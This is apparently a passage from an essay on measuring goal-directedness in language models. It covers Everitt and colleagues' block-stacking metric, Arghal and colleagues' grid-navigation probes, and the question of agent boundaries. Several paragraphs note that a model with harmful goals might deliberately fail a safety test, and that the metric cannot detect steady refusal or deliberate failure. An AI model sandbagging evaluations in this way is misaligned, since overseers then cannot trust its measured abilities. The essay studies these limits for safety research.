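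The two views can disagree when a search relies on a wrong model of the world. One reader of *Selection vs Control* held that every system with an internal search is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another objected that a program with a wrong model may search very well and achieve nothing outside itself. The first replied that the program's memory still moves towards the best answer it can find. The first reader is right about the program's memory, and the second is right about the program together with its surroundings, but someone who wants to know whether the program is dangerous needs to consider the larger system.

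### Able but unwilling

In Shah's example, Shah could probably lock puppies in cages but never would. Adding Shah to a room with puppies and cages therefore doesn't produce an optimizing system for caged puppies, so in Shah's terms Shah has failed to solve the task. Someone who only watches the room can't tell whether Shah is unable or unwilling to cage them. Shah suggested fixing this by attaching a specification to each task and asking what the system would do if it adopted that specification as its goal. That question is about a changed version of Shah, so someone has to decide what to change and what to keep the same.

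The same confusion affects tests of AI, since a program that performs badly may lack an ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

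A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random actions.

Suppose that a model must stack two of three blocks to make the tallest possible tower, and the blocks are 10, 9 and 6 cm tall. The possible towers are 19, 16 and 15 cm, so random choices average 16.7 cm. Two models both build towers that average 17.5 cm. The first measures blocks well enough to average 18.8 cm, so it scores 0.39, its share of the possible improvement over random choices. The second measures poorly and could not average more than 17.5 cm, so it scores 1. The first scores lower because it doesn't fully use its ability to measure.

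The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, so the model needs to average several readings. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it the separate task of estimating one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations that added errors the size of the model's to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result is their estimate of what the model could do.

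They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs on each task and three, four or five blocks. Besides the tallest tower, they set three other tasks:

- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
- building those towers while 20% of the model's actions turned into random ones and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia interrupted it 20% of the time
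- building equal towers without knowing the heights in advance

Most models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on the tasks that required measuring are too uncertain to tell whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got readings of 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. Three of these were above the maximum block height of 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

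Models that performed well did not always make a full effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers. They did no better than the other models when they also had to choose which towers to build and cope with interruptions, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not reach its estimated ability.

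Longer conversations can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To test this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the whole task themselves. But organizing a task is also an ability, as is judging how many measurements are enough, and a model that lacks that judgement would look unwilling on this test. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general plan, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

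The puppy example shows a more basic limit. The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that refused to cage a puppy would probably also refuse to catch one, so it would do as badly on the small tasks as on the whole task. Its estimated ability would then match its actual performance, giving a score of 1, or 0/0 if both were no better than chance. The test detects effort that fades as a task grows, but not steady refusal or deliberate failure. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that has learned in training to keep its answers short may be pursuing brevity perfectly when it stops measuring.

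### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, study a model's internals as well as its behavior. They point out that consistent failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals, and that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that suits it. They gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. They ran the model 10 times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and had six wall densities.

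The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was not just following habits such as moving right. The team then added a key, which sometimes opened a door on the way to the goal and sometimes had no use.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
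|---|---|---|
| Locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two shortest routes, one with a useless key | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

In the grid without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. Measuring only whether the model reached the goal would hardly reveal this, because it nearly always did. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% is weak evidence that the key did harm, since a four-point gap could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each kind. The attraction to the key is clearer, though it might come from a belief that keys are useful rather than a desire for one.

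Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that recover particular facts from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Before the model reasoned in words, its activity held more information about the map and the model's longer plans, and afterwards it held more about the next move. An observer can use this information to check whether a wrong move makes sense given the goal's position on the model's map. If it does, the move would reflect a mistaken belief rather than a lack of effort.

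This is closer to what Shah and Flint wanted from intent alignment, but still far from it. The probes find where the model represents the goal square that its prompt specifies, which does not show that the model wants to reach it. A probe can also recover information that the network stores but never uses. The probes only look for what the researchers thought to ask about, so they would miss a goal that nobody suspected.

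### The boundary in the tests

All these tests start with an agent boundary. Everitt and colleagues describe a model as a rule that turns inputs into actions, and their random baseline needs a list of possible actions. Arghal and colleagues give their model four moves. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that behavioral and mechanistic methods both begin by treating the agent as one node in a probabilistic network that represents its environment.

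Part of the block experiment would work without a boundary around the model. Researchers could treat the computer and the blocks as a single system, swap a few blocks while it runs, and see whether it still builds good towers. That would measure robustness in Flint's sense. It would not show whether the model could have done better, because that requires observing the same model in an easier setting. Any test for unused ability needs a part that researchers can move between settings. The boundary around that part matters only when the part moves, so it could be as temporary as the mask Krakovna and Kumar used in the Game of Life.

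The boundary of a language model on its own is easy to draw, because text goes in and text comes out. It is harder to draw when the model keeps notes, uses tools or passes work to copies of itself. Everitt and colleagues tested models without these. If a program that recorded every measurement led a model to take more of them, the model's goal-directedness score would rise, and researchers would have to decide whether the model itself had become more goal-directed or whether the score now measured the model and the program together.
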